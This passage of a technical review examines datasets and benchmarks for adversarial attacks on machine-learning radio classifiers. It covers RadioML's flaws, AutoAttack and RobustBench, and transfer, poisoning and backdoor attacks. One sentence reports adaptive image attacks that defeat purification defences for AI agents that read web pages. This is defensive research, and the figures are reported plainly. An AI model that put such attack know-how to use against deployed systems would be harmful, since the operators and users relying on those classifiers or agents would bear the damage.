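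It is harder to say how these rules apply to someone who records a busy band but never decodes the signals, and the answer may differ between countries. A university that wants to publish such recordings would need legal advice, and having to get it is a reason to record something else.

Researchers can avoid capturing strangers' messages by recording only their own traffic. For the WiSig dataset, transmitters sent random bytes to an access point. For their Bluetooth recordings, Jagannath and colleagues sent a phone a 103 MB text file containing thousands of identical lines. Both datasets still contain signals from commercial devices.

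Filling packets with random bytes protects privacy less well in Wi-Fi sensing, because the channel state information (CSI) is still sensitive. Researchers need volunteers who agree to the release of their data, whether or not the recording includes an attack.

Researchers can also publish something less revealing than raw samples. *RFDataFactory* (Chowdhury, 2022), a presentation about a site for sharing radio datasets, recommends sharing features instead of raw data, or converting I/Q samples into spectrograms, which show how a signal's power is spread over time and frequency. NITRD calls for research into formats that protect privacy but remain useful for new questions, and notes that the science behind them is poorly understood.

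Releasing spectrograms instead of raw signal recordings can remove information that attack research needs. A typical spectrogram, like the scans in *WiFiSpectralJam*, lacks the signal's phase, so it would suit only attacks on models that take spectrograms as input.

Privacy concerns are a well-documented obstacle to publishing recordings from public bands, whether the signals are clean or attacked. They do little to explain the lack of laboratory attack recordings, since researchers can fill those signals with meaningless data.

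### Who can obtain the DARPA collection?

The largest known collection of data for RF fingerprinting comes from Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. BAE Systems' *DARPA contract to apply machine learning to the radio frequency spectrum* (2018) announced a $9.2 million award under the programme to develop algorithms that help commercial or military users make sense of the growing number of radio signals.

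Jagannath and colleagues report that DARPA's RFMLS dataset covers 5,117 Wi-Fi transmitters and 5,000 ADS-B transmitters, which aircraft use to broadcast their position. Zhang and colleagues report that it holds more than 11 terabytes of data from over 10,000 devices. It covers about 58 times as many transmitters as WiSig, which has 174.

Jagannath and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the dataset "is not available to the public", but Zhang and colleagues include it in a 2026 survey of datasets available for building wireless models. The 2023 statement is probably more reliable, because Jagannath and colleagues were specifically comparing which fingerprinting datasets are open. Access could have changed since then, but being listed in a survey is weak evidence that it has.

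Software from the programme is easier to obtain. *RFMLS NEU*, a code repository from Northeastern University's part of the programme, contains programs for preparing the recordings and for training and testing fingerprinting models. Its documentation describes all the code as unclassified. But users need to have the Wi-Fi and ADS-B recordings on their own computers already, and the instructions don't explain how to get them.

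Teams in the programme could train on the recordings and publish their results. Outsiders can read the papers and run the code on other data, but they cannot repeat the experiments on the same signals unless DARPA or a contractor gives them access. DARPA's reasons for not releasing the recordings are a matter of conjecture, but may include military sensitivity or private traffic in the Wi-Fi recordings.

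Releasing the collection would greatly help research on clean fingerprinting but would help attack research less directly. The descriptions mention only ordinary transmissions, so other groups would still have to compute their own perturbations, though they could do so on the same signals.

### Defence funding, export control and commercial data

Defence funding adds a step before release. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has a form, the *Data & Software Release Request Template*, for researchers who want to publish data. Applicants have to explain how the release would benefit the Air Force and say whether the data has any connection with a military platform or application. They also have to state whether the metadata contains export-controlled information. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology and technical data to other countries or foreign nationals, and posting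 a file on a public website makes it available to both.

Such a form shows that a review exists, but it doesn't show that AFRL often refuses. Some defence-funded data has been released. GENESYS Lab's *Dataset for the First Radio-Frequency Spectrum-Sharing Challenge (RFSSC)* contains the signals from a 2024–2025 contest that AFRL co-sponsored. The Army's 40 TiB contest dataset was open too. But both were made for outside competitors, so their sponsors had planned to share them from the start, which is much easier than clearing recordings made for another purpose.

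Attack recordings could plausibly face closer scrutiny than clean ones if they show how to defeat a system that the military uses, although neither the form nor the workshop report mentions attacks on machine learning models. The NITRD participants expected defence security to limit what people can share about spectrum use in general. They suggested, among other things, that sensors near a military test site could switch to a lower resolution during sensitive operations.

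Companies want to control their private databases because the data gives them a commercial advantage, according to one workshop observation. NITRD reports that large commercial datasets on spectrum use already exist, but they may be too expensive for researchers and government users. Buyers also have no established way to check the datasets' quality.

These points concern data about how people use the spectrum, most of which would be useless for testing an evasion attack. Network operators could supply more valuable recordings from working base stations in many places, but they would have to weigh customer privacy and trade secrets against a benefit that goes mostly to others. An operator would have even less reason to publish a successful attack on its own network, though this too is an inference.

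### Do researchers get enough credit?

A common explanation for the shortage of datasets in science is that they take a long time to make and earn less credit than new methods. This fits radio security research well. A group can compute a new attack on RadioML and publish the results without recording any signals. If it instead spends months recording attacks for a public dataset, other groups get much of the benefit.

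The evidence that universities or journals undervalue radio datasets is indirect. NITRD calls incentives for sharing spectrum data a fundamental challenge and asks how data holders could benefit from sharing it. But that discussion was about a possible market for data held by agencies and companies, not about academic careers.

Some researchers do seem to expect credit for sharing data. *Datasets Release* asks anyone who publishes work based on its recordings to cite the team's conference paper. The US National Science Foundation also supports sharing by funding RFDataFactory, which has 38 open datasets, according to Watson.

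Datasets still take money and time after the signals are recorded. At the NITRD workshop, an official from the US spectrum agency NTIA noted that data costs money to collect, maintain and secure, and becomes obsolete without upkeep. MITRE's *NRDZ RF Datasets* page announces labelled recordings from a field exercise in November 2025, with release planned for 2026–2027. The team must first annotate the signals and check the labels against transmission logs.

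Even a released dataset may be hard for others to reuse. Watson complains that every programme invented its own metadata format, and recommends SigMF, an open standard for describing radio recordings. SigMF does not entirely solve the problem, because groups still adapt it. Jagannath and colleagues used a modified version, and the Northeastern team made its own extension. Metadata for an attack recording would have to identify the model under attack and give the perturbation's strength, in addition to details such as the sample rate and transmitter. Releasing a dataset becomes less attractive as a group has to design more of this metadata itself.

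### Could recorded attacks help attackers?

Researchers, universities or funders might be reluctant to publish a dataset of working attacks because it could help someone carry them out. This is speculation, and none of the calls for more data described here cites fear of misuse as a reason for the shortage.

The danger of releasing a dataset would depend on what it contains. A perturbation computed for one stored signal and one laboratory network gives an attacker little that the published algorithms don't already provide. A recording made at the victim's receiver is even harder to reuse, because it includes the effects of the original channel. Universal perturbations are more worrying, because an attacker could reuse them. If one worked against a classifier in a commercial product, publishing it could put users at risk before the manufacturer had a fix.

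Sagduyu and colleagues have proposed a wireless version of the National Vulnerability Database. Attackers can read that database too, but it is public because defenders need to know what to repair. The same reasoning could also support releasing wireless attack datasets, though the comparison is imperfect. A software company can often fix a flaw with a small update, whereas a vulnerable classifier may need retraining and may still be open to similar attacks afterward.

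Researchers have already released recordings related to cruder attacks. Drexel University's *Mitigating RF Jamming Attacks at the Physical Layer with Machine Learning Dataset* (2022), which anyone can download, contains the data from a study of defences against jamming. Jamming needs no knowledge of a model, so this release does not show whether data on evasion attacks would be safe to publish. A group could avoid most of that risk by attacking only research models that no product uses.

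## Is RadioML good enough as the common test?

RadioML is a reasonable test for comparing attacks and defences in software, as long as researchers agree on the network, the data split and the examples to leave out. It can't show how robust a real receiver is. The older of its two main datasets contains errors, outsiders can't fully check the newer one, and networks trained on RadioML can fail on signals from another source that use the same modulation schemes.

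### How RadioML became the default

In 2016, radio researchers lacked the shared datasets that image and speech researchers had. In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) offered simulated signals as a common baseline. They also released the software that generated the signals, but urged others to use the finished dataset so that results would be comparable. They hoped to publish new benchmarks at least once or twice a year, yet the newest one in common use dates from 2018.

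Popularity then became a reason to choose RadioML. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) uses RML2016.10a because it is public and other papers use it. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) calls RadioML the "industry standard dataset". Papers still report RadioML results for new classifiers, including *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026).

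### What the files contain

O'Shea and West made RML2016.10a with GNU Radio, a free software-radio toolkit. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all symbols are equally likely, and the analogue ones carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. A simulated channel adds fading, delayed copies of the signal, noise, and drifting errors in frequency and sampling rate. The software then cuts out random 128-sample pieces, 1,000 for each of the 11 modulation schemes at each of 20 SNRs, from -20 to 18 dB.

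RadioML 2018.01A comes from *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* by O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017). It covers 24 modulation schemes at 26 signal-to-noise ratios from -20 to 30 dB, with 4,096 examples of each combination, each 1,024 samples long. Each simulated signal has its own random pulse shape, timing, phase, frequency error and fading. O'Shea and colleagues included dense schemes such as 256-QAM in worse conditions than engineers would normally use them, and expected accuracy to stay far below 100%.

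They also recorded 1.44 million examples sent between two radios almost side by side in a laboratory, all at an SNR of about 10 dB. DeepSig describes the released set as partly recorded, which is hard to reconcile with the file, where only 98,304 examples are labelled 10 dB. The file's name also includes "OSC.0001", which matches a simulated set in the paper with a clock-error setting of 0.0001. Most of the released signals, and perhaps all, are probably simulated.

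Each example has labels for its modulation scheme and SNR, but the files do not give the transmitted symbols or the channel. A researcher therefore can't count the bit errors a perturbation causes, which Flowers and colleagues did in their own simulation. The SNR label in the 2018 set is also ambiguous. O'Shea and colleagues define it as energy per symbol divided by noise density, while other researchers read it as total signal power over total noise power. At eight samples per symbol, the two definitions differ by 9 dB.

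RadioML's licence, Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets anyone share modified copies for non-commercial purposes, with credit and under the same terms, so researchers can publish attacked versions.

### Why scaling matters to an attack

The strength of an attack with a given budget depends on the scale of the signal. O'Shea and West report scaling every 128-sample example to unit energy, so that its squared magnitudes add up to one. An FGSM perturbation changes each of the example's 256 numbers by $\varepsilon$, so its energy is $256\,\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2.6% of the example's energy.

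For the 2018 set, O'Shea and colleagues normalised the signals to unit variance before passing them to the network. If that means an average power of one per I/Q sample, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation with $2\varepsilon^2$, or 0.02%, of the signal's power. One attack would then be 128 times as strong as the other relative to the signal, even though both have the same nominal budget.

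Researchers should measure the scale in the file instead of trusting the description. For instance, if the code divided each example by the sum of its magnitudes, a constant-amplitude signal would be about 11 times smaller than at unit energy, and the same $\varepsilon$ would again be 128 times as strong.

Noise complicates this further, because scaling applies to the whole received example. Suppose a perturbation has a fraction $r$ of the example's total power. Its perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the perturbation's power divided by that of the legitimate signal alone, is then

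$$\text{PSR} = r\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right),$$

with the SNR as a plain ratio of total powers. At 18 dB the correction is negligible. At -20 dB it is a factor of 101, so a perturbation with 1% of the example's power is as strong as the signal itself.

### Errors in the 2016 set

Sathyanarayanan (2024) examined the code behind RML2016.10a in the dissertation *Characterization of intended and unintended RF emissions*. The dissertation reports faults in how the code simulates frequency errors, sampling errors, the channel and the SNR, and in the order in which it applies these effects. It also reports faults in one of the modulation schemes, GFSK, and in the source material, such as an audio recording that begins with 10,000 samples of noise.

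Sathyanarayanan corrected the code and generated a replacement, RML22. A network trained on RML22 outperformed one trained on the original by 23% when both classified RML22 signals. That comparison favours the network trained on RML22, because its training and test signals came from the same generator. But the coding errors are a problem however large the gain is. The software for the 2018 set is not available, so outside researchers cannot check it in the same way.

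At least one class in the 2016 set seems to contain no signal. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) report that the AM-SSB examples are pure noise. PSR has no meaning for these 20,000 examples, which make up an eleventh of the set. In another paper, they report that the AM-DSB examples are also pure noise. A cautious researcher can leave out all three analogue schemes, as the 2019 attack study did, and keep 160,000 examples.

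*Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, 2022) reports a subtler flaw. The 2016 software used the same random seed for every modulation scheme, so they all went through the same channel effects. A network could learn to compensate for that particular channel instead of learning what distinguishes the schemes.

Some attack researchers have already switched to RML22. *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (2024) uses 1.26 million examples generated with the RML22 code.

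### Small and large networks score alike

Boegner and colleagues also tested whether the 2018 set is hard enough for modern networks. They used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers in which larger models are usually more accurate. They trained on a random 80% of the roughly 2.5 million examples and used the other 20% for validation.

The smallest network, B0, overfitted immediately, improving on the training examples but not on the others. Boegner and colleagues then added random alterations to the training signals and trained B0 and the much larger B4 on identical schedules. Both reached comparable accuracy at every SNR and eventually overfitted. Boegner and colleagues concluded that the dataset was too limited for networks of this size.

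Larger networks in this family did no better in the experiment, but the cause is less certain. If many examples are too noisy for anyone to classify, they limit the accuracy of small and large networks alike. Boegner and colleagues were also introducing a rival dataset, Sig53, with 53 classes and SNRs from -2 to 30 dB.

Two networks with similar accuracy on clean signals may differ in robustness, so the 2018 RadioML set could still distinguish them under attack. Other experiments show that it does distinguish some networks this way.

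### Training on one set and testing on another

In *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) asked whether a network that does well on RadioML can recognise modulation in general or only in RadioML's signals. They used the 2018 RadioML set and a second public set from the CSP Blog, a site about signal processing. The second set contains 112,000 long simulated signals, which they cut into 3.58 million pieces of 1,024 samples. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, to identify six modulation schemes that both sets contain.

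| Training set | Test set | Convolutional network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2018.01A | CSP Blog | About 20% at all SNRs | About 20% at all SNRs |
| CSP Blog | RadioML 2018.01A | About 60% at higher SNRs | About 50% at higher SNRs |

Guessing among six schemes would give about 17%, so the networks trained on RadioML had learned almost nothing that carried over. Noise can't explain the failure, because accuracy did not rise with SNR. Networks trained on the CSP Blog signals did better, probably because those signals vary more in symbol rate, frequency error, pulse shape and power.

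A mismatch between datasets is not always this damaging. When O'Shea and colleagues trained a network on simulated signals and tested it on their laboratory recordings, its accuracy fell only from 94% to 87%. But they had picked the best match from several simulated channels, and the recordings were unusually clean.

Neither group attacked its networks in these tests, so the consequences for robustness are an inference. If a network relies on quirks of RadioML, a perturbation may work by disturbing those quirks. The same perturbation could then fail against a network trained on other signals, and a defence that protects the quirks could be useless for that network too.

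### Robustness depends on the dataset

Maroto and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison of datasets. Their first paper used 20-step PGD to attack the same type of convolutional network on the two RadioML sets and on a cleaner set of their own, with 16 digital schemes at an SNR of 20 dB. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) added a residual network and adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of signals a network still classifies correctly under attack.

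| Network | Training | Dataset | No attack | PSR -25 dB | PSR -20 dB | PSR -15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Standard | RML2016.10a | 58.6% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% |
| Convolutional | Standard | RadioML 2018.01A | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | Standard | Maroto and colleagues' own | 100% | 25.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional | Adversarial, -20 dB | RadioML 2018.01A | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
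| Residual | Standard | RadioML 2018.01A | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Residual | Adversarial, -20 dB | RadioML 2018.01A | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |

At a PSR of -20 dB, the convolutional network kept 32.5% accuracy on the 2016 set and 5.1% on the 2018 set. A paper that reported only the 2016 result would make the network look six times as robust as one that reported only the 2018 result. Part of the gap comes from the number and kind of classes, since 24 modulation schemes are harder to tell apart than 11.

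Adversarial training on the 2018 set made both networks more robust to attack but much less accurate on clean signals. The residual network's accuracy at -20 dB rose from 17.7% to 32.5%, while its accuracy on clean signals fell from 60.8% to 36.1%.

Some of the remaining errors may be correct classifications of signals that the attack has changed. After adversarial training on the 2016 set, the convolutional network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM. Maroto and colleagues believe that the perturbation was strong enough to turn one scheme into the other. A simple calculation supports this. With both schemes at equal average power, moving every 16-QAM symbol halfway to its nearest 64-QAM neighbour takes about 1% of the signal's power (a PSR of -20 dB). Past that point, "64-QAM" is arguably the right answer, but the benchmark counts it as a successful attack.

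### Examples too noisy to label

Noise alone can have the same effect. In *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022) point out that a very noisy signal may look more like a different modulation scheme than the one that produced it. Even an ideal classifier's output would then differ from the label. They call such cases "numerous" in tests of modulation classifiers.

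With known noise and a known channel, one can calculate how likely each scheme is. For received symbols $r_t$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of I and Q, the likelihood of a scheme $M$ with $|M|$ possible symbols $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$L(M) = \prod_t \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s \in M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{|r_t - s|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum is large when the received symbol lies close to one of the scheme's possible symbols. When the noise is much larger than the gaps between symbols, similar schemes get nearly the same likelihood, and no classifier can reliably choose between them. Short examples make this worse because they contain few symbols. At eight samples per symbol, 128 samples hold only 16 symbols, too few to show all the points of 64-QAM.

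Such examples distort a robustness score by diluting the loss on readable signals and by counting spoiled guesses as lost accuracy. Suppose half of a test set with 11 classes is unreadable. A classifier that gets 90% of the readable half right and guesses on the rest has a clean accuracy of about 49.5%. If an attack cuts accuracy on the readable half to 60% and spoils all the lucky guesses, overall accuracy falls to 30%. The reported loss is 19.5 points, of which 4.5 come from guesses that showed no skill, while accuracy on readable signals fell by 30 points.

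Half of the examples in the 2016 set and 10 of the 26 SNR levels in the 2018 set are below 0 dB. Some of these signals are still readable, but a single average across all SNRs mixes them with clear ones. Boegner and colleagues recommend reporting one overall accuracy to make comparison easier. That is defensible for Sig53, which leaves out most very noisy signals. On RadioML, robust accuracy at each SNR is far more informative.

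Maroto and colleagues tried to fix the labels as well. They generated 260,000 signals with known channels and trained a network on calculated probabilities instead of fixed labels. When noise was the only channel effect, robust accuracy rose from 19.5% to 27.3% under standard training, and from 54.7% to 59.4% under adversarial training. Removing the mislabelled examples achieved part of the gain. With fading, the benefit to robustness nearly disappeared. Nobody can apply the method directly to RadioML, because its files lack the channel information needed for the calculation.

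### DeepSig's advice and the case for RadioML

DeepSig no longer promotes the RadioML datasets as a standard. Its current notice says they are available for "historical and educational usage" and that DeepSig can't support them. DeepSig recommends that researchers doing new work build their own datasets from real data.

This is sensible advice for someone building a product. As advice for a whole field, it would make results harder to compare.

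The reasons for keeping RadioML are mostly practical. It is free, its flaws are partly known, and attack researchers have a decade of earlier results on it. The 2016 set is small enough for almost anyone to use, whereas the IEEE DataPort download that includes the CSP Blog signals is 50.61 GB. Size matters more in attack research than in ordinary classification because adversarial training takes so much computation. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* doesn't study attacks, yet it uses only half of the 2018 set because of limited hardware.

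Results on RadioML are harder to compare with earlier work than the shared name suggests, even when the attack settings match, because papers use different parts of the data. *HFEMCNet* trains on 72,000 examples from the 2016 set, the 2019 attack study leaves out three classes, and *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* keeps only the half with SNRs of 0 dB or higher.

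### Which questions RadioML can answer

RadioML can show whether one attack algorithm finds stronger perturbations than another against the same trained network. Errors in the simulation matter less in this comparison because they affect both attacks. The comparison is most convincing on high-SNR digital signals, when researchers list the test examples and calculate the PSR from measured power. RadioML can also expose a weak defence. If a defence fails against a small perturbation in these simple simulations, its designers need a good reason to expect it to work better elsewhere.

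A defence's success on RadioML is much weaker evidence than its failure, because the defence may depend on the dataset's quirks. Its designers should repeat the test on signals from an independent source. The gap between the 2016 and 2018 results also shows that robust accuracy on RadioML is not an estimate for any real receiver.

RadioML has no labels for devices or people, so researchers can't use it to study attacks on RF fingerprinting or Wi-Fi sensing. They also can't properly test a perturbation added at the transmitter. The stored signals have already passed through an unknown channel, so researchers can't work out how that channel would have changed the perturbation.

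## Can an attack be stored in a dataset at all?

An attacked copy of RadioML would be easy to publish, but researchers couldn't use it to measure how robust a new model is. An attacker computes an evasion attack against a particular model, so a file of perturbed signals tests only whether an attack on one model also misleads another. A defended model can pass that test and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Other attack data, including poisoned training sets and recordings of spoofed transmissions, are still useful when stored in a file.

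### An invented example

Suppose two models recognise QPSK from two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each computes a score and outputs "QPSK" if the score is positive. Model A's score is $3x_1 - 2x_2$, and model B's is $-2x_1 + 3x_2$. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.3.

| Input | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean QPSK signal (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Attack computed on A (0.7, 1.3) | -0.5 (wrong) | 2.5 (correct) |
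| Attack computed on B (1.3, 0.7) | 2.5 (correct) | -0.5 (wrong) |

The two models are equally vulnerable, but on a dataset of signals like the one in the second row, A would have a robust accuracy of 0% and B would have 100%. If B's designers presented it as a defended version of A, these results would appear to confirm that the defence works.

The error always goes in this direction. Let $\delta_i$ be the stored perturbation for signal $x_i$, within the budget $\varepsilon$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the model $f$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

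$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i].$$

The left side is the share of signals the model gets right under every allowed perturbation, and the right side is its score on the file. The score can therefore prove that a model is weak, but not that it is strong.

### Static and adaptive tests

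A static test uses attacks that are not adapted to the defence. Some defences pass because they deprive the attacker of useful gradients, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several causes, including steps that have no usable gradient and random changes to the input. For example, if a defence rounds its input, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Harmful perturbations may still exist, and an adaptive attacker can look for them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

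Defences can perform much worse against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines defences for AI agents that read pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know the defence to 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The attacker who knew the defence also had more attempts, which may explain some of the drop. A page counted as lost if any of several perturbations worked, including the original one.

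### What AutoAttack found

Recomputing attacks for each model helps only if the attacks are good. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in PGD: its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction.

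Croce and Hein made the step size adjust automatically and added a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. One network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, kept 79.67% accuracy under the improved PGD with cross-entropy. With a targeted version of the new loss, it kept 41.16%.

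Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines these two versions of PGD with two other attacks. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Square Attack searches at random, using the model's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. The settings are fixed, so researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

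AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences. One CIFAR-10 network had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for an early adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the first network's accuracy fell to 26.93% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.04%.

### How RobustBench recomputes attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

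RobustBench fixes the test images, the threat model and the attack suite. The attacker knows the whole model, and on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers who want a verified entry submit their trained model, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it. The perturbations therefore differ between models, but are computed by the same rules.

The organisers exclude models that AutoAttack can't test reliably. These are models with zero gradients, random predictions or an optimisation procedure that runs for each input. They also publish any lower robust accuracy that others obtain with a different attack.

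AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues cite a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. The 18.50% figure was suspect because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had done much better than the attacks that do. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens.

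The choice of attack can favour one kind of defence. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) compares adversarial training with purification, in which a generative model cleans the input before classification. Purification did better under AutoAttack, while adversarial training did better under a version of PGD that averages over the purifier's randomness. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers can break purification defences for images by computing gradients through the whole cleaning process.

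### Recomputed attacks on radio classifiers

Radio researchers have used AutoAttack, but using it does not guarantee an adaptive test. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a modulation classifier with a purifying network in front. They used the 10 dB signals from RadioML 2018.01A and ran the attacks for 10 iterations, whereas Croce and Hein used 100.

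Their results suggest that they computed the attacks on the classifier alone. With the main denoising setting and a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 42.30% under PGD and 46.73% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should normally reduce accuracy more. With the strongest denoising, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD (38.97%) than on clean signals (37.69%), which should hardly ever happen if the attack is computed on the complete system.

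Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the attacks took the purifier into account, and using different test signals for each attack could also produce such differences. They report robust accuracy under PGD at least 20.58% higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training. That advantage could shrink or disappear under an adaptive attack, which should be easy to test because the purifier processes each signal in a single pass and adds no random noise.

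Other radio researchers choose their own sets of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers* (2024) uses five white-box attacks on RML2016.10a, including FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses a different five. So radio researchers are already used to recomputing attacks, but these results don't come from a common suite.

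AutoAttack would need some changes to become that suite. Croce and Hein designed it for images, whose pixel values typically lie between 0 and 1, while I/Q samples can be negative. The new loss also uses the third-highest class score, which a detector with two classes, "signal" and "noise", doesn't have.

### What a transfer test measures

Researchers can use stored perturbations to measure how much damage an attacker can do without access to the victim's model. This is a realistic test because many wireless attackers would lack that access, but the result depends heavily on the models involved.

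In image recognition, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) computed perturbations against four convolutional networks at once. A basic attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on those four, but 32.2% of the time on a vision transformer, a different type of network, and 20.6% on a purification defence. In Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested AutoAttack's version of PGD on activity recognition. On one dataset, at the largest budget, the attack succeeded on average 64.8% of the time on the model under attack and 14.5% on other models.

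How well an attack transfers depends as much on the surrogate model as on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a well-chosen surrogate can make an attack seem more transferable than it is. Croce and colleagues found that perturbations computed against robust image models transferred poorly to ordinary ones.

In wireless, the attacker and victim also receive signals through different channels. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated a radio that transmits only when its classifier finds the band empty. The attacker trained a surrogate on signals received at its own location and tried to make a busy band look empty. Giving the surrogate more layers than the victim's network made almost no difference. Moving the attacker farther from the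 signal source lowered the attack's peak success rate, even when the attacker's distance to the victim stayed the same.

Adesina and colleagues note that attacks on models trained on time-domain signals may not work on models that use frequency-domain features. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) therefore distinguishes attackers who don't know the network's architecture, those who don't know the form of its input, and those who know neither. A transfer dataset that recorded which of these the attacker lacked would be more informative than one labelled "black-box".

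Such a dataset should also include perturbations of several strengths. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, found that one image attack was more effective than another at small perturbation sizes but less effective at larger ones.

### What can go into a dataset

The table lists data that researchers can store and the question each kind can answer.

| Stored data | Question |
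|---|---|
| Perturbed test signals | Do attacks on the listed surrogate models mislead this model? |
| Poisoned training set | Does this training method produce a sound model despite the poison? |
| Backdoor trigger and triggered test signals | How often does the trigger produce the attacker's chosen class, and can a defence find or remove it? |
| Universal perturbation | Does this model withstand a signal prepared without seeing its input? |
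| Jamming recordings | How much accuracy does the model lose to this interference? |
| Spoofing recordings | Does the model accept an impostor as a legitimate device? |
| Clean signals with measured attacker channels | Does an attack computed for this model still work after passing through this channel? |
| Frozen target models | Is a new attack stronger than earlier ones? |

Poisoning attacks suit a shared dataset well, because the attacker alters the training data before the model is trained. Every group can train on the same poisoned files and compare results. The poisoned samples may still depend on a model, however. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) computes them on a surrogate model, and they work better when the surrogate's gradients resemble the target's. An attacker who knows how a defence filters training data could also design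 samples to get past the filter.

An attacker can choose a simple pattern as a backdoor trigger without computing gradients, as Salmi and Bogucka did with amplifier distortion. A dataset would need clean and triggered versions of the same test signals, so researchers could separate the trigger's effect from ordinary errors.

A universal perturbation takes up no more space than one signal, and researchers can add it to any compatible recording. But it depends on the model used to compute it, so using a stored perturbation against any other model tests whether the attack transfers. A model trained on that perturbation may become robust to it but remain vulnerable to others.

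Researchers can record jamming and spoofing attacks without a target model. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the attacker uses her own transmitter to imitate legitimate devices' signals. Fingerprinting networks can learn a transmitter's position as well as its hardware, so if all the spoofing recordings come from a single position, a network could look secure when it has only recognised that the attacker is in a different place from the legitimate device.

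With measured channels, researchers can compute a new attack for each model and still give every attacker the same path to the receiver. Using the same path matters because a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel can fail at another receiver, according to *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). The test would still be a simulation, although it would use a measured path.

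Unlike stored attacks, frozen models keep the target fixed so that researchers can compare different attacks. RobustBench offers more than 80 such models for download. A collection needs several models because researchers can tune attacks to a popular one. On one much-tested CIFAR-10 model, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

### A dataset of attacks and a benchmark that generates them

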